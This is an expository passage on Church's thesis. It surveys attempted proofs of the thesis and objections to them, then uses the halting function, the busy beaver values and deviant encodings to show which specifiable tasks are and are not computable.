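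Mendelson also argued that the exact side of the thesis is less exact than it looks. Recursive functions are functions, mathematicians define functions as sets of ordered pairs, and he thought the concept of set "no clearer than that of function". He listed other cases where mathematicians had identified an intuitive notion with an exact one, such as Karl Weierstrass's definition of a limit and Alfred Tarski's definition of truth. Nobody calls these "theses", and Mendelson thought Church's thesis might deserve acceptance just as much. But as Murawski notes, mathematicians often accepted such identifications because they simply saw them to be right, or because of arguments that mixed intuition with ordinary mathematics. The list is therefore better evidence that people can reasonably accept the thesis without proof than that they can prove it.

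Smith points out that a vague description can pick out exactly the same things as a precise one. In the right circumstances, "those guys over there" refers to exactly Kurt, Stephen and Alonzo.

The hard half of Church's thesis, that every effectively calculable function is recursive, still differs from these examples because it is about all effective methods. A proof therefore needs an exact condition that every effective method must meet. To show the converse, that recursive functions are calculable, we only need to recognise particular methods as effective.

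### The squeezing argument

Kreisel found a way to use such a condition, though he applied it to logic, not computation. *On the methodology of informal rigour* traces the argument to his 1967 paper "Informal rigour and completeness proofs", and Smith (2010) explains it in *Squeezing arguments*. Suppose we have an informal notion, an exact condition that is clearly sufficient for falling under it, and another that is clearly necessary. These conditions usually leave unclear cases in between. For example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but many heights in between are unclear. If someone can prove that everything that meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one, then the informal notion covers exactly the same things as the two exact conditions, however loosely it was explained.

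Kreisel's informal notion was validity. An argument in the language of the predicate calculus is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, however we reinterpret the words other than "every", "and" and so on. This leaves some things unsettled, such as whether the reinterpretations may use collections of objects too big to form a set. An argument with a proof in a standard system of logic is valid, because each rule of the system is valid. A valid argument also has no counterexample among the natural numbers. For instance, "everything bears R to something, so there is something to which everything bears R" is invalid because it fails when R means "is less than". Every number is less than some other, but no number is greater than all of them. The mathematics behind Gödel's completeness theorem shows that an argument with no counterexample among the natural numbers always has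 a proof. This completes the squeeze, so the valid arguments are exactly those with a proof, whether or not we allow collections too big to form a set.

Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church’s Thesis Again*, makes the same kind of argument for the thesis. The sufficient condition is that a function is recursive, and the easy half covers that. For the necessary condition, Turing's description of a person with a tape is too narrow. People who calculate on paper insert extra pages and throw away old working, so the shape of their workspace changes. Smith therefore uses much looser conditions, which the Soviet mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii worked out in the 1950s:

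- There are finitely many different symbols.
- The symbols sit in cells, and labelled arrows lead from each cell to others. The network can have any shape, as long as there is a limit on how many arrows leave one cell.
- At each step only one patch of the network is active, namely the cells within a fixed number of arrows of a central cell.
- A step can replace this patch with another of limited size, with new symbols, cells and arrows, and can move the centre a limited distance. It leaves the rest of the network alone.
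- A finite list of instructions settles what to do with each kind of patch, how to write down the input and how to read off the output.

A sum on squared paper meets these conditions without first being copied onto a tape, since one arrow leads directly from the 7 of 47 to the 8 of 38 below it. The limits can be arbitrarily large, provided that they stay fixed for a given method, so a single step could rewrite a patch the size of a galaxy. Nobody would call that a simple step, but a necessary condition may admit steps that aren't simple as long as it excludes none that are.

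The remaining part of the squeeze is a theorem. Everything in such a network is finite, so we can code its state after each step as a number, and let the code be 0 once the procedure has stopped. A primitive recursive function then gives the code for any input and any step. To get the output, we search for the first step at which the code is 0, go back one step and decode the answer. Searching for the smallest such number is one of the allowed ways of building recursive functions, so the function computed is recursive. Smith adds that the limits can grow during the procedure, provided that some primitive recursive function of the input and the step number bounds them.

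The argument's only informal premise is that every effective method meets the Kolmogorov–Uspenskii conditions. Smith defends it by asking which condition an effective method could break. His reasons for the limits on symbols, patches and jumps are much the same as those Turing gave for a person doing a computation. These reasons rely on a requirement from Hartley Rogers's 1967 textbook on computability, that there is a fixed limit on the ability a person needs to follow any one instruction. If the premise holds, the thesis doesn't depend on anyone's failure to find a counterexample.

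*In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* opposes the argument. It argues that the thesis cannot be proved and is in any case false, because human minds can effortlessly compute things that no Turing machine can. Such a power would threaten Smith's premise, or the thesis itself, only if people used it by following fixed instructions with paper and pencil.

Dershowitz and Gurevich have a more technical doubt. They think an algorithm need not fit the limits that Kolmogorov put on the states of a calculation, such as the limit on the number of arrows from a cell.

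### Axioms for a single step

Church wrote to Kleene that Gödel had suggested in the 1930s that one might state axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and "do something on that basis". Sieg did this for Turing's human calculator. As Boker and Dershowitz explain, he reduced Turing's limits to two principles. The calculator can immediately recognise only a limited number of configurations, and can change only those they immediately recognise.

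Sieg's axioms describe a calculation as a series of states, each a finite object built out of sets, together with a finite list of patterns and an operation G. Every state contains exactly one largest part that fits a pattern on the list. G turns this part into a region of the next state, and the rest is copied unchanged. For example, when the machine that adds 1 to 1011 starts to carry, the relevant part is the last 1, which it is scanning, and the digit to the left. G changes the last 1 to 0 and moves the scanning position one digit to the left, and the first two digits stay as they are. Sieg proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever a calculator of this kind can. The informal premise is that a person following an effective method satisfies the two principles, and that the axioms express those principles correctly.

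Sieg's definition has another informal element. A calculator handles numerals, so we can't say which function they are calculating until we know which number each numeral stands for. Sieg asks for "suitable encoding and decoding" without explaining "suitable", but the choice of notation affects what a machine can compute. For example, a notation could write n in binary and then add a final digit, which is 1 if the nth Turing machine ever prints a 0 and 0 if it never does. With this notation, a machine could answer a question that Turing proved no machine can answer, just by reading the last digit.

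Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but argues that this problem defeats attempts to use Turing's work to analyze what "computable" means. We would have to require that the link between numerals and numbers be computable, which is the notion we were trying to analyze. Boker and Dershowitz instead propose requiring that all the recursive functions stay computable in whatever notation people choose. The strange notation fails this test because no machine can add 1 in it. If a machine could, it could start from the numeral for 1, keep adding 1 until it reached the numeral for n, and read off the answer for n, which no machine can do for every n.

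Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church’s Thesis*, start from a more general picture. They don't require the states of a calculation to be strings, networks or sets. They have four postulates, which in simplified form are:

1. A method moves through a sequence of states, and each state determines the next one, if there is a next one.
2. A state is a collection of objects with functions defined on them. Nothing about the objects matters except what the functions reveal.
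3. A fixed, finite list of expressions controls every step. If these expressions have the same values in two states, the method makes the same changes in both.
4. At the start, the method has only the input and operations that are undeniably calculable. For numbers, these are operations of school arithmetic, such as adding, multiplying and comparing.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers illustrates this. A state contains two numbers, a and b. At each step, unless b is 0, the old b becomes the new a, and the remainder from dividing a by b becomes the new b. Starting with 48 and 36, we get 36 and 12, and then 12 and 0, so the answer is 12. The expressions a, b, 0 and a − (a ÷ b) · b, where ÷ drops any remainder, are enough to determine every step. The third postulate rules out checking in a single step whether any number below n has the same value as n under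 some function f, because the number of values to look up grows with n. A method can still check this over many steps. The fourth postulate rules out starting with a built-in operation that determines whether a given machine ever prints a 0.

The proof uses Gurevich's earlier result that any process satisfying the first three postulates behaves, step for step, like a finite program made of commands of the form "if this holds, set that to such-and-such". If the program starts with only school arithmetic, it is easy to simulate in an ordinary programming language by storing, looking up and updating its current values. Idealised versions of such languages compute only recursive functions.

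Dershowitz and Gurevich label their theorem "Church's Thesis": "Every numeric (partial) function computed by an arithmetical algorithm is (partial) recursive." A partial function may have no value for some inputs. An arithmetical algorithm is defined as any process that satisfies the four postulates. Taken literally, the theorem is about a class of mathematical objects, not people or effective methods. To derive Church's thesis from it, we need the premise that every effective method for calculating with numbers satisfies the postulates.

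Dershowitz and Gurevich support the second postulate by pointing out that mathematicians have managed to present every kind of static situation as a collection of objects with functions on them. This is inductive evidence, like the absence of counterexamples to the thesis, but it comes from the whole of mathematics. The postulates leave out procedures that toss coins, interact with their surroundings as they run, or spread the work over many processors. That is reasonable in an account of what Church had in mind, because classical algorithms fix every step. Gurevich believes that the postulates capture classical algorithms, but that no definition can capture the most general kind of algorithm.

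A second version of the theorem allows a method to use other objects, such as strings, matrices or graphs. The fourth postulate then requires the starting operations on these objects to match recursive functions when numbers stand in for the objects. Boker and Dershowitz find this somewhat circular, because it uses recursiveness to say what a method may start with. A version they published in 2005 avoids the problem. At the start, it allows only finite data and a naming system that gives each object exactly one name built from basic symbols, such as S(S(S(0))) for 3. The two versions yield the same notion of effectiveness.

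### Kripke's argument from the completeness theorem

In *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem* (2000), Kripke was reacting to a 1996 paper by the logician Robert Soare. Kripke thought writers from Gödel onwards had put too much emphasis on Turing's work as the justification for the thesis. His own argument is similar to Turing's argument II.

Kripke starts from the claim that a calculation is a deduction, in which each step follows from a finite set of instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of putting 2 in the storage place r and then adding 3 to whatever is in r, from which it follows logically that r contains 5. Kripke also assumes what Martin Davis called Hilbert's thesis, that the steps of any mathematical argument can be stated in the language of the predicate calculus with identity. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever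 follows logically from premises in this language has a proof in the calculus. So if the result of a calculation follows from the instructions, it has a proof, and a Turing machine that searches through all proofs will eventually find it.

Turing's version began with descriptions strong enough to prove each figure. Kripke assumes only that each result follows from the instructions, and Gödel's completeness theorem then guarantees that a proof exists.

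No machine can carry out the instruction "write 1 if machine n ever prints a 0, and otherwise write 0", and by Kripke's standard it does not describe a calculation. If machine n prints a 0, the answer 1 follows from the instruction and the machine's table in a finite number of steps. For the instruction to describe a calculation, the answer 0 would also have to follow for every machine that never prints a 0. But then a machine could settle every case by searching through proofs, which is impossible, so for some machines no answer follows from the instruction and the table.

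The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that one can represent the successful execution of any list of instructions as a deduction, so Kripke has not identified anything special to computation. But his proof only requires every effective calculation to be a deduction, so it does no harm if other things are deductions too.

Hilbert's thesis is the more important premise, since it connects how people reason with a particular formal language. The computer scientist Michael Rabin called the argument circular, because Kripke takes for granted that a Turing machine can check proofs in the predicate calculus, while someone who doubts Church's thesis may think there is a stronger logic whose proofs can be checked effectively but not by a Turing machine. It might be better to say that the argument replaces one surprising possibility with another. Rabin himself said that he would be equally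 surprised by a machine stronger than Turing's and by a notion of computation that can't be expressed in first-order logic.

According to Boker and Dershowitz, Kripke said of any abstract machine whose steps don't follow in this way, "I don't regard it as a computation at all". This is close to Church's position in 1936, because Kripke rules out the possible counterexample by deciding what the word "computation" means.

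### Do the proofs only move the thesis somewhere else?

Murawski raises an objection that applies to all of these proofs. Anyone who proves the thesis from axioms for computability must show that the axioms fit the informal notion, and that claim is "Church's thesis again, though at another level". Boker and Dershowitz report the complaint that the postulates just move the goalpost.

One reply is that every proof starts from unproved assumptions. Nobody has proved that the usual axioms of set theory capture the whole idea of a set, yet mathematicians prove theorems from them. This is a good answer to the objection that the thesis can't be proved in principle, but it gives no reason to believe the axioms used to prove it.

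Dershowitz and Gurevich have a better reply. Anyone who thinks there may be an effective method for a non-recursive function has to reject at least one of their postulates, so the "continual verification" that Post asked for can concentrate on those. This is progress if the postulates are easier to judge than the thesis, and they seem to be. The thesis is about every function that anybody could calculate by any method of any length, while the third postulate is only about how much one step can depend on. We can check whether any step of a proposed method needs unlimited information.

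The case for the thesis is also stronger because the premises differ. A counterexample would have to violate the Kolmogorov–Uspenskii conditions, Sieg's principles and one of the four postulates, and involve a calculation that nobody can express as a deduction in first-order logic. The premises are not independent, since most of them go back to Turing's analysis of a person calculating, but Hilbert's thesis comes from experience with mathematical proofs.

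Some critics also find the postulates insufficiently formal, but Boker and Dershowitz think this can be fixed. Once the postulates were formalized, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) could verify every step from them to the theorem. It still could not verify that effective methods satisfy the postulates, because that is a claim about an informal notion.

### Open texture

The philosopher Stewart Shapiro holds that the word "computable" originally had open texture, meaning that its ordinary use left some cases unsettled, and that mathematicians settled them as they developed the theory. For example, the function D from the previous section has a value, D(4), with so many digits that nobody could ever write it down. People who had only seen ordinary sums had no rule for deciding whether D was computable. Logicians decided to ignore how long a calculation takes but to insist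 that each step be easy, because that produced a fruitful concept. If the theory developed entirely through decisions like this, the thesis would be more like a definition than a theorem.

Smith agrees about the early decisions but thinks Shapiro draws the wrong conclusion from them. He distinguishes the loose everyday idea of what someone can compute, the sharper but still informal idea of an effective method, and exact notions such as Turing computability. Moving from the everyday idea to the effective method involves choices, and nobody could apply a squeezing argument to the everyday idea, which doesn't settle whether people or machines are doing the computing. Church's thesis concerns the move from effective methods to Turing machines. Whether that move also involves choices is in dispute, and Smith complains that Shapiro passes too smoothly from the first move to the second. If the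 squeezing argument works, the sharper informal idea already determines exactly which functions are calculable.

Kalmár's argument against the thesis, from a colloquium in 1957, depends on what he meant by "effectively calculable". He called a function effectively calculable if a person could find each of its values in finitely many steps, and he expressly did not require the same method for every input. In his example, as Murawski describes it, f is a recursive function of two numbers, and g(p) is the smallest y for which f(p, y) = 0, or 0 if there is no such y. Kleene had shown that g is not recursive for a suitable f. If there is such a y, a person can find it by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. If there isn't, the person can try to prove this by any correct means and, if they succeed, write 0. So if the thesis were true in Kalmár's sense of "calculable", there would have to be some p for which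 no such y exists, although nobody could prove this by any correct means. He found this too peculiar to accept.

Kalmár's procedure is not an effective method in the usual sense, because nobody can write down in advance how to find all the proofs. Turing had allowed for something similar in 1936, when he said that people might be able to calculate as many digits as they liked of a certain uncomputable number, but would need essentially new methods as they went along. So Kalmár and Turing drew the boundary of "calculable" in different places, as Shapiro would expect, but they need not have disagreed about any fact.

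A defender of Shapiro could raise the same point against Smith. The squeezing argument needs Rogers's fixed limit on the ability that one instruction can demand, and Rogers wrote this three decades after Turing's paper. Perhaps the limit was another decision, which Turing's success had made seem obvious. Some of the sharper idea is certainly older than Turing's paper. Dershowitz and Gurevich quote the logician Heinrich Behmann, who in 1922 asked for completely determined general instructions that would settle any logical claim in a finite number of steps. His request included no explicit limit on what a single step may demand, but instructions that leave nothing to the person's judgement come close to implying one.

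## Is every task with a definite correct output computable?

Church's thesis covers only tasks that have an effective method, but several well-known writers have credited Turing with a much broader result. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that Turing's results entail that an ordinary digital computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can compute "any rule-governed input-output function", that is, display "any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever". Daniel Dennett made a more modest claim in 1978, that a universal Turing machine can perform every task for which there is a "clear recipe composed of simple steps".

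The mathematician John von Neumann drew a similar conclusion from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's model of nerve cells in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A cell fires one unit of time after enough pulses reach its excitatory inputs, provided that none reaches an inhibitory input. A cell that needs one pulse can express "or", and a cell that needs two can express "and". Von Neumann took McCulloch and Pitts to have proved that some finite network of these cells can realise "anything that can be completely and unambiguously put into words". He doubted that people can put everything into words, and gave visual recognition as an example.

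Read literally, von Neumann's claim is false even for some simple tasks. Suppose the input is a row of ones followed by a row of zeros, and the task is to say whether the rows are equally long. A network of ten cells has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of firing. There are 1,025 possible rows of 0 to 1,024 ones, so at least two of them, say those with 5 and 700 ones, must leave the network in the same pattern, and it then responds to both in the same way. If it correctly answers yes when 700 zeros follow 700 ones, it also wrongly answers yes when 700 zeros follow 5 ones. A bigger network makes the same kind of mistake on longer rows. A Turing machine can do the task by crossing off one symbol from each row at a time, because its tape is unlimited. The claim is true if the inputs have a maximum length, and von Neumann may have been thinking only of tasks like that.

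In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Jack Copeland treats the Churchlands' claim as part of a widespread myth about Turing's 1936 paper. Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can, and he argued that Turing machines can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that claims like the Churchlands' are true if words such as "rule" and "recipe" refer only to effective methods. This reading suits Dennett, since a recipe made of simple steps is already close to an effective method. It turns the Churchlands' first sentence into Church's thesis, though they would still be wrong to say that Turing's results entail it. It fits their second sentence less well, because a pattern can be systematic even if nobody has a method for producing it.

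### Four ways to specify an output

When people say that someone can specify the correct output of a task, they may mean any of four things:

1. A definite output exists for each input. Imagine tossing a coin once for every whole number. The function that pairs each number with the result of its toss has a definite value everywhere, but there may be no way to describe it except by listing all the tosses.
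2. A finite definition fixes the output. Church's function about the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ had a one-sentence definition long before anyone had a method for calculating it.
3. Someone can test a proposed output. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check the answer "89 and 97" by multiplying.
4. A rule produces the output, as the table for adding 1 does for binary numbers.

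Mathematicians can prove that some tasks have a definite output for every input, and even a finite definition, but are not computable. Church's thesis is about tasks that have an effective method, while von Neumann's claim is about tasks that have a finite definition. The Churchlands' phrase "rule-governed" could mean either, because a rule may be true of all a function's values without helping anyone calculate them. *Objective and Subjective Specifications* (2017) suggests extending the thesis to "all objective specifications", which also sounds like a claim about definitions. Whether having a test for correct outputs is enough to make a task computable depends on what the test can confirm.

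### More functions than programs

If a task need only have a definite output, counting is enough to show that some tasks are not computable. A program for a Turing machine is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so we can list all programs from shortest to longest, with programs of the same length in alphabetical order. We can then label every program with a whole number, its position on the list.

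They are not enough to label all the functions, even if we consider only yes/no questions about positive whole numbers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose somebody claims to have a complete list of these functions, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The first four rows and columns might look like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
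| f₃ | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| f₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| New function | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The new function reverses each value on the diagonal. It differs from f₁ on input 1, from f₂ on input 2, and in general from fₙ on input n, so it isn't on the list. Since this works for any list, no list is complete. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and Copeland uses the same kind of reasoning to show that some functions on the whole numbers are uncomputable.

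Almost all infinite sequences of coin tosses are uncomputable. If the coin in the example above is fair, the probability that the tosses match the output of some Turing machine is zero. This is because each particular infinite sequence has probability zero, and only countably many sequences are computable, at most one for each program.

Definitions are also finite strings, so the same argument shows that most functions have no definition in any given language whose words have precise, fixed meanings. Nobody could set most of these uncomputable tasks, because nobody could say which function they meant. A defender of von Neumann could therefore accept the counting argument and still hold that a machine can do every task people can describe. To refute this position, we need an uncomputable function with a definition.

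### The halting function

The best-known example is the halting function. In Copeland's version, it takes the code of a program and an input for that program. Its value is 1 if the program eventually stops on that input, and 0 if it runs forever. For example, the machine that adds 1 to a binary number stops on every number, so the value for its code and 1011 is 1. If we change one of its rules so that it keeps moving right in the same state when it reaches the blank after the last digit, it never stops, and the value for the changed machine's code and 1011 is 0.

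Many writers say that Turing introduced the halting function and proved that it is uncomputable. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) quotes the philosopher Graham Priest and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, among others, and Copeland also credited Turing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now attributes the halting problem to Martin Davis in the early 1950s. Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0.

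To prove that no Turing machine computes the halting function, suppose that one does and call it H. Given the code of any program and any input, H always stops, and it prints the correct value. We can use H as a part of another machine, D, which takes the code of a program and does the following:

1. D makes a second copy of the code.
2. D runs H on the two copies, with the first as the program and the second as the input. H prints 1 if the program would stop when run on its own code, and 0 if it would not.
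3. If H printed 1, D moves right forever. If H printed 0, D stops.

A finite table can specify all of this, so D is a Turing machine and has a code. We can run D on its own code. If D stops, H must have printed 0, which means D does not stop. If D runs forever, H must have printed 1, which means D stops. In both cases H is wrong about D, so H does not compute the halting function.

Adding the correct answer about D to H as a special case produces a new machine, H′, and the same construction gives a D′ that H′ gets wrong. The proof shows only that no single machine is right about every program and input, not that there is a particular program whose behaviour nobody can ever work out. For any given program and input, either a machine that always prints 1 or a machine that always prints 0 gives the right answer.

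No program in any language can compute the halting function, though some readers suspect that the proof depends on a trick of self-reference. *Objective and Subjective Specifications* gives an example of such a trick in the question "Can any L-program correctly answer 'no' to this question?", where an L-program is a program in some programming language L. If an L-program correctly answered "no", the right answer would be "yes", which is a contradiction. So no L-program can correctly answer "no", which makes "no" the right answer, and a program in a different language can print it. By contrast, whether a given program stops on a given input doesn't depend on who is asking or answering, and switching to another language doesn't help, because Turing machines can compute whatever programs in the other language can.

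A University of North Carolina handout has an even shorter proof of a related result. Suppose a machine T stops on exactly those codes whose programs run forever when given their own code. If T stops on its own code, then by definition it runs forever on that code. If it runs forever on its own code, then by definition it stops on it. Both cases are contradictory, so T does not exist. The question whether a program runs forever on its own code is therefore not even semi-decidable, meaning that no machine can confirm every case where the answer is yes. The question whether it stops is semi-decidable, since we can run the program and wait for it to stop.

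We can often prove that a function is uncomputable by a reduction, which means showing that a machine for it would let us build a machine for a function already known to be uncomputable. University of Waterloo's *Uncomputable Functions* starts with the function SelfReject, whose value is 1 for a program that outputs 0 when run on its own code, and 0 for every other program. A machine that computed SelfReject would have to give the wrong value on its own code, so no such machine exists. The notes then show that with a machine for the halting function, we could compute SelfReject by checking whether a program stops on its own code, printing 0 if it does not, and otherwise running it and looking at the output. So no machine computes the halting function either.

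A machine that computed the halting function could settle some open problems in mathematics just by following its table. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with only 25 states that checks each even number after 2 by trying every pair of smaller primes, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and was still unproved in 2025, is that no such number exists, so it is true exactly if this machine never stops. Another machine, with 744 states, stops exactly if the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers is false.

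The halting function has a definite value for every input and can be defined in two sentences, but no Turing machine computes it. If Church's thesis is true, no person can calculate it by an effective method either. Copeland points out that Turing's work implies the opposite of what the Churchlands claimed, since there are perfectly systematic patterns of response that no Turing machine can produce.

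### The busy beaver

The mathematician Tibor Radó wanted very simple examples of uncomputable functions, and in 1962 he introduced one as a game. The entries are all the Turing machines with n states that use only the symbols 0 and 1, each started on a tape filled with 0s. Among the machines that eventually stop, the winner is the one that leaves the most 1s on the tape, and that number of 1s is the function's value at n. Radó also defined a second function, S(n), as the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before stopping.

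For two states, the following machine takes the most steps. It starts in state A.

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | none | stop |

| Step | State | Symbol scanned | What the machine does | 1s on the tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves right | 1 |
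| 2 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves left | 11 |
| 3 | A | 1 | moves left | 11 |
| 4 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves left | 111 |
| 5 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves right | 1111 |
| 6 | B | 1 | stops | 1111 |

Every other two-state machine either stops within six steps or never stops, so S(2) = 6.

There are only finitely many machines with n states. A machine's table has one row for each combination of state and symbol, so it has 2n rows. Each row either stops the machine or gives one of two symbols to write, one of two directions and one of n next states, so there are 4n + 1 possible rows and (4n + 1)²ⁿ possible tables. S(n) is therefore the largest number in a finite list, and it has a definite value for every n.

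| States | Possible tables | S(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 59,604,644,775,390,625 | unknown |

No program computes S(n) for every n, because we could use it to compute the halting function. To find out whether an n-state machine ever stops on a tape of 0s, we could compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop, since no n-state machine that stops takes longer. To find out whether a program M stops on an input x, we could write the table of a new machine that writes x on the tape and then does what M does. (If M uses more symbols, the new machine can write each of them as a string of 0s and 1s.) The new machine stops on a tape of 0s exactly if M stops on x.

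Any number larger than S(n) would do just as well as S(n) itself, so no computable function is always at least as large as S. Even a function that grows as fast as Ackermann's is smaller than S(n) for infinitely many n.

People can still work out individual values of S. In 1963 Radó called the outlook for S(4) "entirely hopeless at present", but in 1983 Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107. A competition in Dortmund that year produced a five-state machine that stops after 134,467 steps, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this was S(5), the maximum for five-state machines.

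To do so, someone had to show that every five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps would run forever. An online collaboration called bbchallenge began this work in 2022. Its members filled in rows of a machine's table only when the machine needed them, which avoided checking the same behaviour repeatedly and left 181,385,789 machines to settle. They then wrote programs called deciders, each of which can settle a large family of machines. Most deciders look for a set of situations (tape, state and scanned square) that includes the start, includes no situation in which the machine stops, and has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set never stops.

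The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many for any computer to run. In the spring of 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a proof, checked by the proof assistant Coq, that S(5) = 47,176,870. Blanchard and colleagues stress that no universal decider can exist, so the skill lies in inventing deciders that quickly cover large families of machines. People had to keep coming up with new ideas, and they may not find the ones that larger machines require.

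For six states, the known lower bound is 2↑↑↑5 steps, and some six-state machine runs for longer than that before stopping. This number is a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, in which the number of 2s is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. The behaviour of some six-state machines also seems to depend on hard open problems in mathematics.

If Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard system of axioms for mathematics, is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(748). Someone has built a machine with 748 states that searches through all the proofs in ZF and stops if it finds a contradiction, so if ZF is consistent, the machine never stops. Suppose ZF could prove that S(748) is some number k. ZF can also prove what the machine does in its first k steps, so it could prove that the machine is still running at that point and therefore never stops. ZF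 could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZF is consistent. Yet S(748) is one definite whole number, and a machine that prints it exists.

### Codes that contain the answer

A machine takes a task's inputs as strings of symbols, and the choice of strings can determine how hard the task is. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but if people wrote every number as a product of primes, the input would be "89 × 97", which is already the answer.

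The same trick seems to make the halting function computable. Suppose, as with the strange notation for numbers in the previous section, that each program's new code is its ordinary code followed by a digit, 1 if the program stops when started on an empty tape and 0 if it doesn't. In *Deviant Encodings* (Copeland and Proudfoot 2003), the machines that appear to solve the halting problem all rely on some such feature of how the input or output is coded. To cheat with the output coding instead, we could have the machine return its input unchanged and stipulate that a program's code, as an output, means "yes" if and only if that program stops.

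This does not contradict the earlier proof. To use the new code on a program M with an input x, we would again need a machine that writes x and then does what M does. But to prepare the input, we would have to write down that machine's new code, and its last digit is the answer we were looking for.

Rescorla gives an example in which the code doesn't have an extra digit. For any set X that contains infinitely many numbers and leaves out infinitely many, strings with an even number of strokes can stand for the members of X, in order, and strings with an odd number of strokes can stand for the rest. A machine can then tell whether a string stands for a member of X by checking whether the number of strokes is even. This works even if X is the set of numbers that code the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, although no Turing machine can decide membership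 of that set in the usual notation if the axioms are consistent. Any function with only finitely many different values is computable in some notation. But some functions are not computable in any notation, as long as each string stands for the same number as an input and as an output.

Rescorla imagines a philosopher who concludes from examples like this that Church's thesis is too narrow, and that we should count more functions as computable by adopting more notations. He answers that a person doing a calculation must have an effective method for working out which number each string stands for. The even-and-odd notation fails this requirement. If people had such a method for it, they could effectively decide whether n is in X by going through the strings in order until they reached one that stood for n, and then counting its strokes. For the code with the extra digit, the natural requirement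 is instead that people be able to write down the code of any program they are given. Reading that code is easy, but nobody has an effective method for writing it.

In *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability* (2010), Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing against Rescorla's charge that such a requirement makes the analysis circular. *The dependence of computability on numerical notations* (2021) proposes a "use criterion" for deciding which notations are acceptable. The criterion makes a mathematical distinction depend partly on practical concerns, which the paper defends by arguing that notation plays a similar role in computing with real numbers.

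The broad claim about specifiable tasks doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. Rescorla points out that the problem arises for numbers, because nothing about a number settles which string should represent it. Strings don't require that choice, so we can define the halting function directly on the tables of Turing machines, written out row by row as in this section. The input is then the text of the program, which anyone who has the program can supply, and no Turing machine gives the right output for every input.

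## If a correct answer can be checked, can a machine find it?

The halting function has an exact definition, but no program can compute it. A test that confirms correct answers is more useful than a definition, and the American computer scientist John McCarthy worked out how much more useful in the summer of 1952. In his 1956 paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, he called a problem well-defined if it comes with a test that confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps. If the solution is wrong, the test may either report this or run forever.

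McCarthy assumed that a Turing machine can carry out any such test, which is Church's thesis applied to tests. Solving a well-defined problem then means working back from a machine's output to an input that produces it. For example, to factorise 8,633, we take a machine that multiplies any two whole numbers and look for an input on which it prints 8,633, such as the pair 89 and 97. In McCarthy's notation, the mth machine computes the function fₘ, and the problem is to find, for a given m and result r, a number n such that fₘ(n) = r.

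### Trying every candidate

Suppose we want a positive whole number x such that x² = 7y² + 1 for some positive whole number y. A simple test for a proposed x tries y = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops if the two sides are equal. This test confirms every correct x, but it never stops on a wrong one. A better test would also stop once 7y² + 1 exceeded x², but McCarthy's definition doesn't require a test to stop on wrong answers.

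If the test of x = 1 never ends, a machine that finishes it before starting on x = 2 will never get to 2. The machine can instead interleave the tests. In each round, it takes one more step in every test it has already begun and then begins one new test.

| Round | Pairs (x, y) that the machine tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2), (2, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) |
| 10 | (1, 10), (2, 9), (3, 8), (4, 7), (5, 6), (6, 5), (7, 4), (8, 3) |

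The search ends at the 53rd pair, because 8² = 64 = 7 · 3² + 1. Every test eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so this method finds a solution to any well-defined problem that has one.

A task is computable if every input has a correct output and a test confirms correct outputs. A machine can go through the possible outputs and print the first one that the test confirms. So every task with a specifiable correct output is computable, if specifying the output means supplying such a test. The halting function is not a counterexample, because no test confirms the answer 0 for every program that runs forever.

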